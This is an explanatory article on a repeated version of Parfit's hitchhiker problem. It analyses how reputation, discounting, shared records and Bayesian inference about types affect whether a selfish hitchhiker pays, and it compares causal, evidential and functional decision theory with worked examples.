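# Parfit's hitchhiker when it repeats: reputation, superrational cooperation and decision theory

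## What is Parfit's hitchhiker problem, and how can it be repeated?

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. A traveller stuck in a desert needs a lift. A driver will take him only if she expects him to pay her when they reach town, where nothing can force him to pay. If he cares only about his own interests, he seems to have no reason to pay once he is there. A driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. He therefore does worse than a traveller who would have paid, although it is hard to identify any act of his that was a mistake.

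The problem is usually described as a single encounter between strangers who will never meet again. In ordinary life, people usually need favours more than once, and others hear about who did not pay last time. A traveller who wants more lifts therefore has a plain reason to pay for this one. That reason resolves the puzzle for some kinds of driver but not for others, and telling them apart requires a fairly exact statement of the one-off problem.

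### The story and its versions

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers a great reward for a lift home. He cannot pay on the spot, so he can only promise to pay later. Parfit stipulates that he is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie he tries to tell. He also stipulates that he knows himself to be "never self-denying", his term for a person who never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows that he would break the promise. The stranger knows this too, so Parfit spends the night in the desert.

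Parfit uses the example to make a point about dispositions. The motorist in the desert is competent at pursuing his own interest, but he loses the lift because he is the kind of person who never acts against it. Parfit sets aside cases like that of a thief whom the police keep catching, who does badly only because he is bad at pursuing his interest. Parfit also considers whether the motorist could get home by deciding there and then to keep the promise. Parfit replies that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the motorist could make that decision, he would have to believe that he was not "never self-denying".

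In *Timeless Decision Theory*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) gives a harsher version. The traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who can read the brief facial expressions that reveal a lie. Both are perfectly selfish. The driver asks whether the traveller will pay $100 from a cash machine in town. The traveller says yes, but the driver recognises the lie and drives off.

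Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) tell the same story with larger figures in *Functional Decision Theory*. The fare is $1,000, dying in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose she recognizes true promises with the same accuracy. Then a hitchhiker who would pay loses on average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who would refuse loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. With these stakes, hitchhikers who would pay do better on average whenever her accuracy is above about 50.03%.

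The puzzle also depends on assumptions that the story leaves unstated, which Greene (2013) sets out in *Rationality and Success*. The hitchhiker cares only about getting home cheaply, so neither promises nor gratitude move him. He cannot bind himself in advance, such as by taking a drug, and he cannot change the choice he will face at the end of the ride. The driver cannot punish him afterwards by as much as the fare. Without these assumptions, the hitchhiker may face a different decision problem, and often an easy one. Repetition indirectly undoes the last assumption, since a driver who can refuse him the next lift or warn other drivers can punish him.

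### Why the two standard theories leave him there

The two most influential theories of rational choice are evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). A follower of EDT chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything he has observed so far, while a follower of CDT chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. Sjölander (2026) formalises the difference in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. For an act *A* and a utility *U*, followers of EDT maximise E(*U* | *A* = *a*), the average utility among cases in which someone takes act *a*. Followers of CDT maximise E(*U*(*a*)), where *U*(*a*) is the utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to *a*.

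The two quantities differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The standard example is a lesion that makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the usual reading, a follower of EDT avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion, while a follower of CDT smokes because abstaining would not remove the lesion. According to Sjölander, decades of debate have produced no consensus on which theory is right.

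In the hitchhiker problem, the two theories give the same answer for slightly different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares reason backwards, starting when the hitchhiker has reached the town and is standing near the cash machine. If he follows CDT, he considers what paying would cause. The lift has already happened, so paying would only make him $1,000 poorer, and he refuses.

If he follows EDT, he considers what paying would be evidence of. In the desert, learning that he was going to pay would have been good news, because drivers pick up people who are going to pay. But he now knows that he is in town, so he compares E(*U* | in town, pay) with E(*U* | in town, refuse). The lift is certain in both cases and only the $1,000 differs, so he refuses too.

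In the desert, each hitchhiker can work out that he will not pay once he is in town, so he would be lying if he said "I will pay." The driver detects the lie 99 times in 100 and leaves him to die. Both hitchhikers would gladly have signed a contract that forced them to pay, if anyone had offered one. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against both theories. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had. They acknowledge that some causal decision theorists accept this inconsistency over time and don't consider it irrational.

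Two newer theories recommend paying. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the hitchhiker chooses as if he were setting the output of his decision function wherever anyone computes or accurately predicts it, including in the driver's prediction in the desert. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) attributes to Wei Dai, he does what looks best from the standpoint he held before observing anything, so seeing the town gives him no reason to refuse to pay.

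### Newcomb's problem and its transparent version

Parfit's hitchhiker is related to Newcomb's problem, an older and much better known problem that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and has otherwise left it empty.

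The two standard theories disagree here. According to EDT, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A follower of CDT replies that the money is already in the box or it is not, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B. Neal (2026) shows in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the theories conflict at any predictor accuracy above 50.05%, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance.

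In the transparent version the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. If the agent sees two full boxes, a follower of EDT now takes both, just as a follower of CDT does, because he can already see the million and taking the extra $1,000 is no longer evidence that it is missing. The hitchhiker is in the same position once he reaches town. Being in town corresponds to seeing the full box, and the fare corresponds to the $1,000 that the agent has to leave. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent, and they find it odd that some philosophers would pay the driver and yet take both boxes. They suspect that these philosophers are swayed by the picture of a man dying in the desert, or of betraying somebody who saved him. Greene also classifies the two problems together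 and calls such cases "open" Newcomb problems, because the agent learns the prediction before he has to choose.

Neal objects that some versions with visible money are not entirely coherent. A perverse participant could resolve to take both boxes if box B is full and only box B if it is empty, and then no prediction about him could come true. The hitchhiker story avoids this problem because the driver predicts only what the hitchhiker would do in town, and if she leaves him in the desert, her prediction is never tested.

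The online reference entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* shows another advantage of the story over the boxes, which is that anyone can understand the driver's reasons. She wants her fare, so it is easy to imagine her, or somebody like her, stopping again next week.

### A hitchhiker who can ask again

Philosophers who work on Newcomb's problem usually exclude repetition deliberately. One of Neal's conditions for a genuine case is that a participant cares only about the money from a single episode and doesn't want to influence later predictions about him. Neal thinks this probably means that nobody may take part twice, and he notes that J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 and thought it contrary to the spirit of the problem. The restriction is useful because a participant who is thinking about the next round may have an ordinary causal reason to take one box, and the case then no longer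 separates CDT from EDT.

Repeating the hitchhiker problem requires dropping that restriction. The repeated problem has no standard formulation, so constructing one involves some choices, and the stakes have to change first. In Yudkowsky's version the hitchhiker dies if refused a lift, so a driver could never respond to a default by withholding later lifts from a hitchhiker who still needs them. The lift should therefore be valuable but not vital, as in Parfit's original case, where the stranded motorist loses only a night.

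Suppose the lift is worth *V* = 10 to the hitchhiker, the fare is *c* = 3, and the trip costs the driver *k* = 1 in time and fuel. A *default* is taking the lift and then not paying.

| Outcome | Hitchhiker gets | Driver gets |
|---|---|---|
| No lift | 0 | 0 |
| Lift and payment | *V* − *c* = 7 | *c* − *k* = 2 |
| Lift and default | *V* = 10 | −*k* = −1 |

Both parties prefer a lift with payment to no lift. But the hitchhiker moves last, when he is choosing between 10 for not paying and 7 for paying. If he decides only on that comparison and the driver knows it, she expects to lose 1 and drives past, which leaves both with nothing.

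The bottom two rows each add up to 9, so a default by itself only moves 3 units from the driver to the hitchhiker. Each lift that never happens loses 9 units, which is why a default's effect on later drivers can matter much more than the unpaid fare.

The driver can expect to gain from stopping without being certain that the hitchhiker will pay. If she thinks he will pay with probability *q*, she expects 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 from stopping, which is at least zero when *q* is at least 1/3. In general, she breaks even at *q* = *k*/*c*. If only four in ten of the people she picked up paid her, she would still gain an average of 0.2 per lift. If the trip cost her 2 instead of 1, the break-even probability would rise to 2/3. The value *V* does not appear in the formula because a selfish driver cares how badly the hitchhiker needs the lift only if it affects whether he will pay.

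### What the driver can see

How the repeated game goes depends partly on the payoffs and partly on whether the hitchhiker keeps meeting the same driver. If he does, she needs only her own memory to hold his past conduct against him. If each driver is new, she has to learn about his conduct from earlier drivers, through gossip or a shared list. Without that information, each lift is another instance of the one-off problem. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses "reputation" to cover both repeated games between the same opponents and games in which a player happens to know how the opponent treated others.

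Suppose that information does get through. The driver wants to know whether this man will pay this time, and she can judge that in more than one way. Greene examines what it means for an agent to be "transparent". Parfit's traveller has visible beliefs, and in parallel cases the philosophers David Gauthier and John Broome wrote about agents with visible dispositions and visible intentions. Greene replies that the other party doesn't ultimately need to know any of these, because a hitchhiker can sincerely believe in the desert that he will pay and then change his mind in town. The driver needs a reliable prediction of the act, and beliefs, dispositions and intentions are only clues to it. The hitchhiker's *record*, meaning what drivers know of his past payments and defaults, is another clue.

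The hitchhiker's record is an unusual clue because it was complete before he started thinking about today's fare. A driver is *record-reading* if her choice depends only on the hitchhiker's past acts, and *disposition-reading* if it depends on a prediction, made from his present reasoning, of whether he will pay this time. Ekman in Yudkowsky's story is a disposition-reading driver, while a driver who only checks a list of defaulters is record-reading.

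Suppose a hitchhiker has paid ten times in a row but will default today, and anyone able to read his disposition could tell. A record-reading driver who refuses only known defaulters stops for him and loses 1, while an accurate disposition-reading driver leaves him by the road. If instead the hitchhiker defaulted last year but would pay today, the record-reading driver passes him by and forgoes 2, while the disposition-reading driver picks him up. The record-reading driver can make both mistakes even if she is careful, because today's decision won't be in the record until the next lift.

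The hitchhiker's choice matters at different times with the two kinds of driver. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* notes that in classical game theory an act in this round can affect only one's future reputation, but if an agent is transparent to any degree, the act he is planning can affect his reputation now. With a record-reading driver, the hitchhiker pays today in order to get lifts later. A follower of CDT can do the same, because paying causes the better record. With a disposition-reading driver who ignores records, and whose successors ignore them too, paying today improves nothing later. It is connected only with a lift the hitchhiker has already had, so a follower of CDT in town sees no reason to pay, however many trips he has made.

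The two mechanisms are easy to confuse. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) addresses the same confusion in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The paper studies cooperation in a single round between players who know how similar they are. It distinguishes this from repeated play, where each player cooperates because the opponent would otherwise defect in later rounds, and warns that some repeated games look deceptively like single-round ones. Similarly, seeing a hitchhiker pay is not enough to tell which mechanism made him do so.

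A driver may use both sources. Records are often easy to check and faces are hard to read, so a sensible driver who is unsure of her face-reading would look at the record too. This complicates the theory. Yudkowsky noted in 2009 that his own theory worked only where the other party's decision depended only on the agent's choice in that particular case. That is true of the driver in the one-off story, but not of a driver who weighs a predicted choice together with a history of earlier ones.

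Finally, the repeated problem must specify whether anyone knows which lift will be the last. This makes no direct difference to a driver who reads dispositions, because she can predict today's payment as well on the last day as on any other. It may be decisive for a driver who reads records, because a self-interested hitchhiker who is about to leave the desert for good has no further use for a clean one. If she knows he is leaving, she has grounds to refuse him however clean his record is. Once both expect that refusal, the lift before it starts to look like a last lift too. If there is always some chance of another trip, the record never becomes entirely useless, and the hitchhiker has to weigh the 3 units he would save by not paying today against the lifts he might lose.

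## When is paying worth it for the sake of future rides?

Suppose every driver in the desert can see the hitchhiker's full record and will never pick him up again if he defaults once. He has just reached town with the fare of 3 in his pocket. If he keeps it, he is 3 better off today but never gets another lift. If he pays, later drivers will still stop for him.

The value of those later lifts to him today depends on his *discount factor* δ, the weight he gives to the next lift relative to this one. It lies between 0 and 1 and covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next lift. A perfectly patient hitchhiker who has a 60% chance of needing another lift has δ = 0.6. So does one who is certain to need another lift but cares only 60% as much about it as about this one. The lift after the next one gets the weight δ², the one after that δ³, and so on.

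### The price of a clean record

If the hitchhiker pays now and keeps paying, his prospects from this moment on are worth

−*c* + δ(*V* − *c*) + δ²(*V* − *c*) + … = −*c* + δ(*V* − *c*)/(1 − δ).

If he defaults, he loses nothing now and gains nothing later, which comes to 0. Paying is therefore at least as good when δ(*V* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *c*. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives δ*V* − δ*c* ≥ *c* − δ*c*, and the term δ*c* drops out, which leaves

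δ ≥ *c*/*V*.

With a lift worth 10 and a fare of 3, he should pay if δ is at least 0.3. At exactly 0.3, all his later lifts are worth 0.3 × 7/0.7 = 3 to him today, the same as the fare. At 0.5, they are worth 7. With Yudkowsky and Soares's stakes, a fare of $1,000 for a lift worth $1,000,000, the threshold falls to 0.001, provided he could survive missing a lift. A one-in-a-thousand chance of needing such a lift again would then be enough reason to pay.

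The condition is simple because a hitchhiker at the threshold might as well pay today and default next time. Paying today costs him *c* and lets him get another lift later, which he takes for free, so the plan is worth δ*V* − *c*.

So a follower of CDT, who refuses to pay in the one-off problem, pays these drivers whenever δ is above *c*/*V*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), John Nash described the same threat in the early 1950s, while commenting on an experiment in which two people played the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times. His strategy, which the encyclopedia calls GRIM, is to cooperate until the other player defects and then never cooperate again. Nash also pointed out that a fixed chance of the game ending has the same effect as a fixed interest rate on later payoffs, so a single δ can stand for both.

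### Refusing him only for a while

Refusing lifts for ever is a harsh response to one unpaid fare, so suppose drivers refuse a defaulter once and then treat him as if he had paid. By defaulting he saves 3 today and loses one lift worth 7 next time, so he pays if 7δ ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 3/7 (about 0.43). If they refuse him twice, the condition becomes 7(δ + δ²) ≥ 3. The table also shows the thresholds for a driver who charges 6 instead of 3, which leaves the hitchhiker 4 from each lift.

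| Penalty for one default | Lowest δ at which he pays a fare of 3 | Lowest δ at which he pays a fare of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One refused lift | 0.43 | none |
| Two refused lifts | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Refusal for ever | 0.30 | 0.60 |

At the lower fare, refusing him two lifts deters him almost as well as excluding him permanently. At the higher fare, a single refusal cannot deter even a perfectly patient hitchhiker, because he saves 6 by defaulting and loses a lift worth only 4 to him after the fare. In general, a single refusal works only if the fare is at most half the lift's value.

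Short penalties have another weakness, which concerns the drivers. Suppose the record shows only the hitchhiker's last trip, and it shows a default. In town he would face the same choice as anyone else: if he pays, his record is clean again, and if he defaults, it stays bad. So if hitchhikers with clean records pay, he will pay too, and a driver who passes him gives up a profit of 2. But if drivers stop for him, defaulting costs nothing and nobody has a reason to pay. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, find the same difficulty with longer records. It is profitable to trust a defaulter whose default is about to drop off the record, and if everyone can see exactly who is in that position, the exclusion of defaulters unravels. (They consider only equilibria that survive small random variations in payoffs.)

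Their remedy is a less informative record. Suppose drivers can see that a man defaulted at some point in his last few trips, but not when. They then can't tell someone whose record is about to clear from someone who defaulted yesterday. The recent defaulter has less to gain by paying, because he still faces several refusals. If a driver expects fewer than a third of the people with such a record to pay, she does best to refuse them all. Drivers who can see complete records could instead agree to ignore anything a defaulter does during his penalty. He would then have no reason to pay for a lift during that time, so no driver would offer him one.

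### What the folk theorem allows

These schemes are examples of the "folk theorem", a family of results about which outcomes repeated play can support in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the standard version, all the players are long-lived. If they are patient enough, repeated play can support almost any division of the gains that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to.

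However, each driver may meet the hitchhiker only once. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays a single round after seeing everything that happened before. An opponent will not give up anything now for a later gain, so she must be doing what is best for her in the round she plays. The theorem still holds with this added constraint.

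Their opening example has the same order of moves as the hitchhiker problem. The short-lived player moves first, the long-lived player responds, and cooperation can last because the long-lived player has a stake in later rounds. If the short-lived player moves second instead, she cheats, and cooperation collapses. The same would happen in the desert if the hitchhiker had to pay before the ride. A selfish driver who would never see him again could take the money and leave, and the hitchhiker's excellent record would not protect him.

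In the hitchhiker's case, the theorem allows a sufficiently patient man any average payoff from 0 to 7 per trip. A driver breaks even if he pays her with probability 1/3, and paying one time in three would give him an average of 7/3 + 20/3 = 9. Fudenberg and colleagues' analysis shows that he can't achieve this, because drivers see whether he paid but not the odds with which he decided. For him to be willing to pay at all, each default must lose him enough later lifts to cancel what he saved. With those losses, he can't average more than the 7 he would get by always paying. He could reach 9 only if drivers could see the odds as well.

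No other scheme works better than refusing him for ever, because the same bound applies to all of them. He can get at most 7 on each later trip, and the worst drivers can do to him is refuse every time. The condition δ ≥ 0.3 comes from comparing these two extremes, so if δ is below 0.3, drivers cannot get him to pay, however they use his record.

Even above 0.3, he may not get a ride. Suppose every driver expects him to default and will refuse him whatever his record shows. If one gave him a ride by mistake, paying her would not win him any future rides, so he would default. The drivers' expectation is therefore correct, and nobody can do better by changing only their own behavior. Fudenberg and colleagues note that repeating the equilibrium of the one-off game in every round is always an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the long-lived player is. CDT's recommendation therefore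 depends on how much the hitchhiker values future rides and on what he believes the drivers will do with his record.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium people will play. When there is only one long-lived player, Fudenberg and colleagues tentatively suggest the equilibrium he likes best, which here is a lift and a payment every time. Models in which opponents think he may be committed to one act give this some support. Li and Pei (2021) recount in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* that, in games where both sides move at once, even a small chance of such commitment removes the equilibria that are worst for a patient player.

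### A last lift that everyone sees coming

So far there has always been some chance of another trip. Suppose instead that everyone knows the hitchhiker will make exactly twenty trips.

He would not pay for the twentieth ride, so the driver refuses him. The nineteenth ride is then effectively his last, so that driver refuses him too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier trip. However patient he is, he gets nothing from twenty trips that could have brought him 7 each, or 140 in all.

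The economist Reinhard Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, gave the best-known example of why this kind of conclusion is hard to accept. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, the store earns 5 there. If he enters, the store can share the market, which earns each of them 2, or fight a price war, which leaves both with nothing. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market. Backward induction then leads to sharing in all 20 towns, which earns the store a total of 40.

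A store owner who ignored the induction could threaten a price war in the first 17 towns. If the threat kept all 17 competitors out and he shared the market in the last three towns, he would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if the first ten competitors entered to test him and he fought them all, he would earn 41.

*A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes a passage in which Selten writes that he would follow the deterrence strategy himself if he were running the store, though he didn't claim to have found an error in the induction. In his experience, mathematically trained people accept that the induction is valid but "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". Game theorists usually present their equilibria as what well-informed, rational players would do, so it is a problem for them that some of the best-informed people would rather do something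 else.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that a player should assign his own probabilities to what others will do later and choose his best act accordingly. Suppose the hitchhiker is on his nineteenth trip and means to default on the twentieth, his last, so that the last lift is worth 10 to him. If he doesn't discount the future, paying 3 now is worth it if it raises the last driver's probability of stopping by at least 30 percentage points. He may well think it does, since the last driver may not have worked through the induction, or may doubt that the hitchhiker has. Fudenberg and colleagues mention a related approach, in which a little uncertainty about the long-lived player's type can sustain cooperation even when the number of rounds is fixed.

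The unravelling also depends on who knows that a trip is the last. Suppose the hitchhiker is perfectly patient and learns only on reaching town whether he will travel again, which happens with probability δ each time. If he will, he pays, because 3 now gets him a lift worth 10. If he won't, he defaults. A driver who knows only the odds therefore expects him to pay with probability δ, and she stops if δ is at least 1/3. The last driver loses her fare, but the earlier lifts go ahead. (A follower of functional or updateless decision theory might pay even for a last lift, but only where the driver's choice depended on predicting him.)

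### False names, silent drivers and wrong entries

The threshold of 0.3 relies on perfect records. Drivers have to know who he is and what he did on every earlier trip, whoever drove him.

Suppose the hitchhiker can change his name freely, and drivers treat a new name as a clean record. He can then refuse to pay after every trip and take a new name before the next. Drivers can respond by always refusing a name the first time it appears. He then loses one lift whenever he changes his name, so paying is worth it under the same condition as for a single refused lift, δ ≥ 3/7. But honest newcomers also have to spend a night in the desert.

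Records can also be more effective when they attach to names that can be sold. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, Kreps (1990) separated a reputation from the person who holds it, so the reputation can outlast him. Suppose a hitchhiker who is leaving for good could sell his name to a newcomer for more than the fare, but a default would make the name worthless. He would then have a reason to pay for his last lift too.

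If drivers don't share what they know, he loses only that driver's future lifts by defaulting. Suppose there are *N* drivers and each trip brings one at random. He then pays if δ(*V* − *c*)/(1 − δ) is at least *N* × *c*. This means δ must be at least 0.3 with one driver, as before, 0.81 with ten and 0.98 with a hundred. The drivers as a group would gain a lot from a shared list. But a driver who will never meet him again gains nothing by reporting him, so someone may have to make reporting easy or reward it.

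Mistakes in the record have little effect on the hitchhiker's incentive to pay, but they harm people who do pay. Suppose that drivers wrongly record 5% of payments as defaults and never again pick up a recorded defaulter. Paying now keeps his record clean only 95% of the time, so the condition becomes 0.95δ ≥ 0.3, which raises the threshold from 0.30 to about 0.32. With a 99% chance of another trip each time, a hitchhiker who always pays could expect 100 lifts if the records were correct, but only about 17 with these errors.

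Refusing him only once per recorded default avoids most of this harm. He would then miss about one trip in 21, and the threshold for paying would rise only from 0.43 to 0.46. Mistakes therefore favor shorter penalties, although drivers are also most tempted to ignore short ones. The same applies if he loses his wallet and can't pay. Bhaskar and Thomas's *Community Enforcement of Trust* (2018), an earlier version of their paper, allows for such involuntary defaults, and there too a record that hides the date of a default sustains temporary exclusion.

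### Strangers who see only a few past acts

In practice, a driver may hear only a couple of stories about the hitchhiker. Heller and Mohlin (2017), in *Observations on Cooperation*, ask whether so little information can support cooperation, and their main result looks discouraging at first.

In their model, random pairs from a very large population play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Before choosing, each player sees a few acts drawn at random from what the other did to earlier partners. A small share of the population is committed to a fixed strategy, whether or not it benefits them. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. Defecting instead of cooperating gains a player *g* against a cooperator and *l* against a defector.

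If *g* is greater than *l*, universal defection is the only stable outcome in the main model, however many past acts people see. Because some people are committed, someone who defected often in the past is more likely to defect now. But when *g* is greater than *l*, defecting is most tempting against a partner who will probably cooperate, so selfish players tend to defect against people with good records rather than bad ones. A bad record brings no punishment, and those who always defect do best.

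Cooperation can survive if *l* is greater than *g* and each person sees at least two of a partner's past acts. Everyone cooperates if this sample shows no defections and defects if it shows two or more. If it shows exactly one, only some people defect. If everyone did, defection would spread, because each punishment is a defection that later partners may see and punish.

The discouraging half of this result does not carry over to the hitchhiker, because the model assumes that both players can defect and that they move at the same time. In the desert only the hitchhiker can default, and he chooses after the driver has stopped. The driver ends up 2 worse off if she refuses a man who would have paid and 1 better off if she refuses one who would have defaulted, so a worse record always gives her more reason to drive on. And since nobody keeps a record of drivers, refusing him can't lead others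 to refuse her.

Heller and Mohlin's extension of the model is closer to the hitchhiker's situation because people see only what a partner did when the other side had cooperated. Cooperation can then survive in every Prisoner's Dilemma. The hitchhiker's record contains only such cases, since he can pay or default only after a driver has given him a lift.

Seeing only a sample still matters, because a driver has to decide how much weight to give a single default. Suppose that the hitchhiker is very patient and defaults on a fraction *x* of his lifts, and that each driver sees two of those lifts, chosen at random. If drivers refuse him when either is a default, his average payoff per trip is (1 − *x*)²(7 + 3*x*), which is highest when he never defaults. If they refuse him only when both are defaults, it is (1 − *x*²)(7 + 3*x*). He then does best by defaulting on about 19% of his lifts, which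 gives him an average of about 7.3 per trip, compared with 7 if he never defaults.

A driver who knew this about him would still stop, because he pays about four times in five and she needs him to pay only one time in three to break even. She expects to gain about 1.4 by stopping. It makes sense for her to overlook one default, but if every driver does so, he has a reason to keep defaulting now and then.

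## Why does a known default make drivers refuse, and can trust be regained?

The penalties considered so far work even if all hitchhikers are alike. But hitchhikers differ, and a driver usually can't see what sort of person a hitchhiker is. A default is evidence about him, so she may refuse to pick him up because of it even if she has no interest in punishing anyone.

### Evidence and penalty

It is hard to tell from a driver's refusal whether she is penalizing the hitchhiker for his default or treating it as evidence that he won't pay. Either way, a selfish driver who will never meet him again refuses only if she thinks the chance of payment is below 1/3. If refusal is a penalty, she thinks the chance is that low because later drivers will turn him away whatever he does today, so he gains nothing by paying. If she treats the default as evidence, her reason is that people who have defaulted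 once are more likely than others to default again.

Suppose a thief took the hitchhiker's wallet on the way into town, and every driver knows it. The unpaid fare is no evidence about his character, so a driver who cares only about evidence picks him up next time. If drivers can't check such stories, a penalty for not paying might still have to apply to him, since otherwise every defaulter would claim to have been robbed.

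Suppose all the drivers agree to forgive old defaults starting Monday. If they had been refusing the hitchhiker as a penalty, he again has a reason to pay, and they can safely give him rides. But if they had been refusing him because he is the kind of man who defaults, the agreement does not make him any more likely to pay.

### The lift he needs to clear his name

Suppose half of all hitchhikers are reliable and pay 90% of the time, and the other half are unreliable and pay 20% of the time. For now, neither kind responds to incentives. A driver who knows nothing about a hitchhiker gives him a 55% chance of paying, so she stops.

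Of every 100 such strangers, 5 of the 50 reliable ones default, as do 40 of the 50 unreliable ones. So 5 of the 45 defaulters, or 11%, are reliable. The probability that a man with one default pays next time is therefore 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.2, or about 28%, which is below the 1/3 a driver needs.

| What drivers know of him | Chance he is reliable | Chance he pays next time | Driver's expected gain from stopping |
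|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 55% | 0.65 |
| One payment | 82% | 77% | 1.32 |
| One default | 11% | 28% | −0.17 |
| One default and one payment | 36% | 45% | 0.36 |

A single payment after the default would bring the drivers' estimate back to 45% and get him lifts again. But he can pay only after a lift, and nobody will give him one if he defaulted on his first trip. The order of his acts therefore affects whether he gets more lifts. If he had paid on his first trip and defaulted on his second, he would still get a third lift, even though drivers infer the same thing from one payment and one default in either order.

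One reliable hitchhiker in ten ends up stranded in this way after a single trip. The drivers aren't making a mistake, since 89% of the men they refuse on these grounds are unreliable. The reliable ones stay stranded because a driver who tests such a man loses 0.17 on average, and the benefit goes to later drivers.

A driver who expected to meet him again might give him a lift to test him. Suppose she could give him up to three lifts, would stop after any further default, and doesn't discount the future. She expects to lose 0.17 on the first lift. With probability 0.28 he pays, and the second lift is then worth 0.36 to her. If he pays again, the third is worth 1.11. Overall she expects to gain about 0.07, so the test is just worthwhile, though it wouldn't be with only two lifts.

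### A small chance that he always pays

Opportunists respond to incentives, and they know that drivers draw conclusions from their behaviour. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, analysed this situation by making one change to Selten's chain-store game: rivals can't rule out that the store is "strong", meaning that it does better by fighting than by sharing the market. However small that chance is, a weak store with enough towns ahead of it fights in order to look strong, and rivals who foresee this stay out of all but the last few towns. Kreps and Wilson also recommend a companion article by Milgrom and Roberts in the same issue, which explores many of the same questions in models with more institutional detail.

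The hitchhiker's version needs two kinds of men. A *committed payer* pays regardless of the incentives, and an *opportunist* pays only when it serves him. Let *p* be the driver's probability that the man in front of her is a committed payer. Everyone knows how many trips remain, and nobody discounts the future.

On the last trip, an opportunist defaults. The driver therefore stops only if *p* is at least 1/3.

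On the trip before that, an opportunist pays for certain if *p* is above 1/3, because paying 3 now gets him a last lift worth 10. Suppose instead that *p* is below 1/3. If opportunists always paid, payment would be no evidence of commitment, so the last driver would refuse and they would have paid for nothing. If they never paid, payment would prove commitment, so the last driver would stop for anyone who had paid, and an opportunist would do better to pay. In equilibrium they therefore randomise, paying just often enough that a payment raises *p* to exactly 1/3. By Bayes's rule, the new probability is *p* divided by the overall chance of payment, so that chance must be 3*p*. The driver on this trip stops if the chance of payment is at least 1/3, that is, if *p* is at least 1/9.

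The last driver is now indifferent between stopping and driving on, and she stops 30% of the time. This makes an opportunist indifferent between paying and defaulting, since he pays 3 for a 30% chance of a lift worth 10.

Each additional remaining trip divides the minimum *p* by 3, so with *n* trips left, drivers stop if *p* is at least (1/3)ⁿ. For five trips, that is 1/243, or about 0.4%. When *p* lies between (1/3)ⁿ and (1/3)ⁿ⁻¹, an opportunist pays with probability *p*(3ⁿ⁻¹ − 1)/(1 − *p*). In general, the minimum is (*k*/*c*)ⁿ, so it falls more slowly when the fare barely covers the driver's cost. If the trip cost her 2 instead of 1, the minimum *p* with five trips left would be about 13%.

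Suppose the hitchhiker faces the same twenty trips, on which he earned nothing under backward induction, but drivers start out believing there is a 1% chance that he is a committed payer. The table shows the case where he has paid for every lift so far.

| Trip | Driver's *p* | Chance she stops | Chance an opportunist pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 1% | 100% | 81% |
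| 17 | 1.2% | 30% | 33% |
| 18 | 3.7% | 30% | 31% |
| 19 | 11% | 30% | 25% |
| 20 | 33% | 30% | 0% |

An opportunist expects 115 (fifteen trips worth 7 each, and then 10). He would get 140 by paying for all twenty lifts. With twenty trips ahead, a starting suspicion of one in 3.5 billion is enough for the first driver to stop.

In this model, a committed payer never defaults, so one default proves that a man is an opportunist. Once drivers are certain of that, backward induction applies to his remaining trips, and they all refuse him. The threat of exclusion comes from this inference, so drivers don't need to punish anyone.

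A defaulter also can't regain trust in the model. Kreps and Wilson assume that backing down once convinces every later rival that the store is weak. They call this assumption somewhat arbitrary at points where a weak store would always have fought, because Bayes's rule doesn't determine what rivals should believe after an event that had zero probability. If committed payers occasionally lost their wallets, one default would lower *p* without reducing it to zero.

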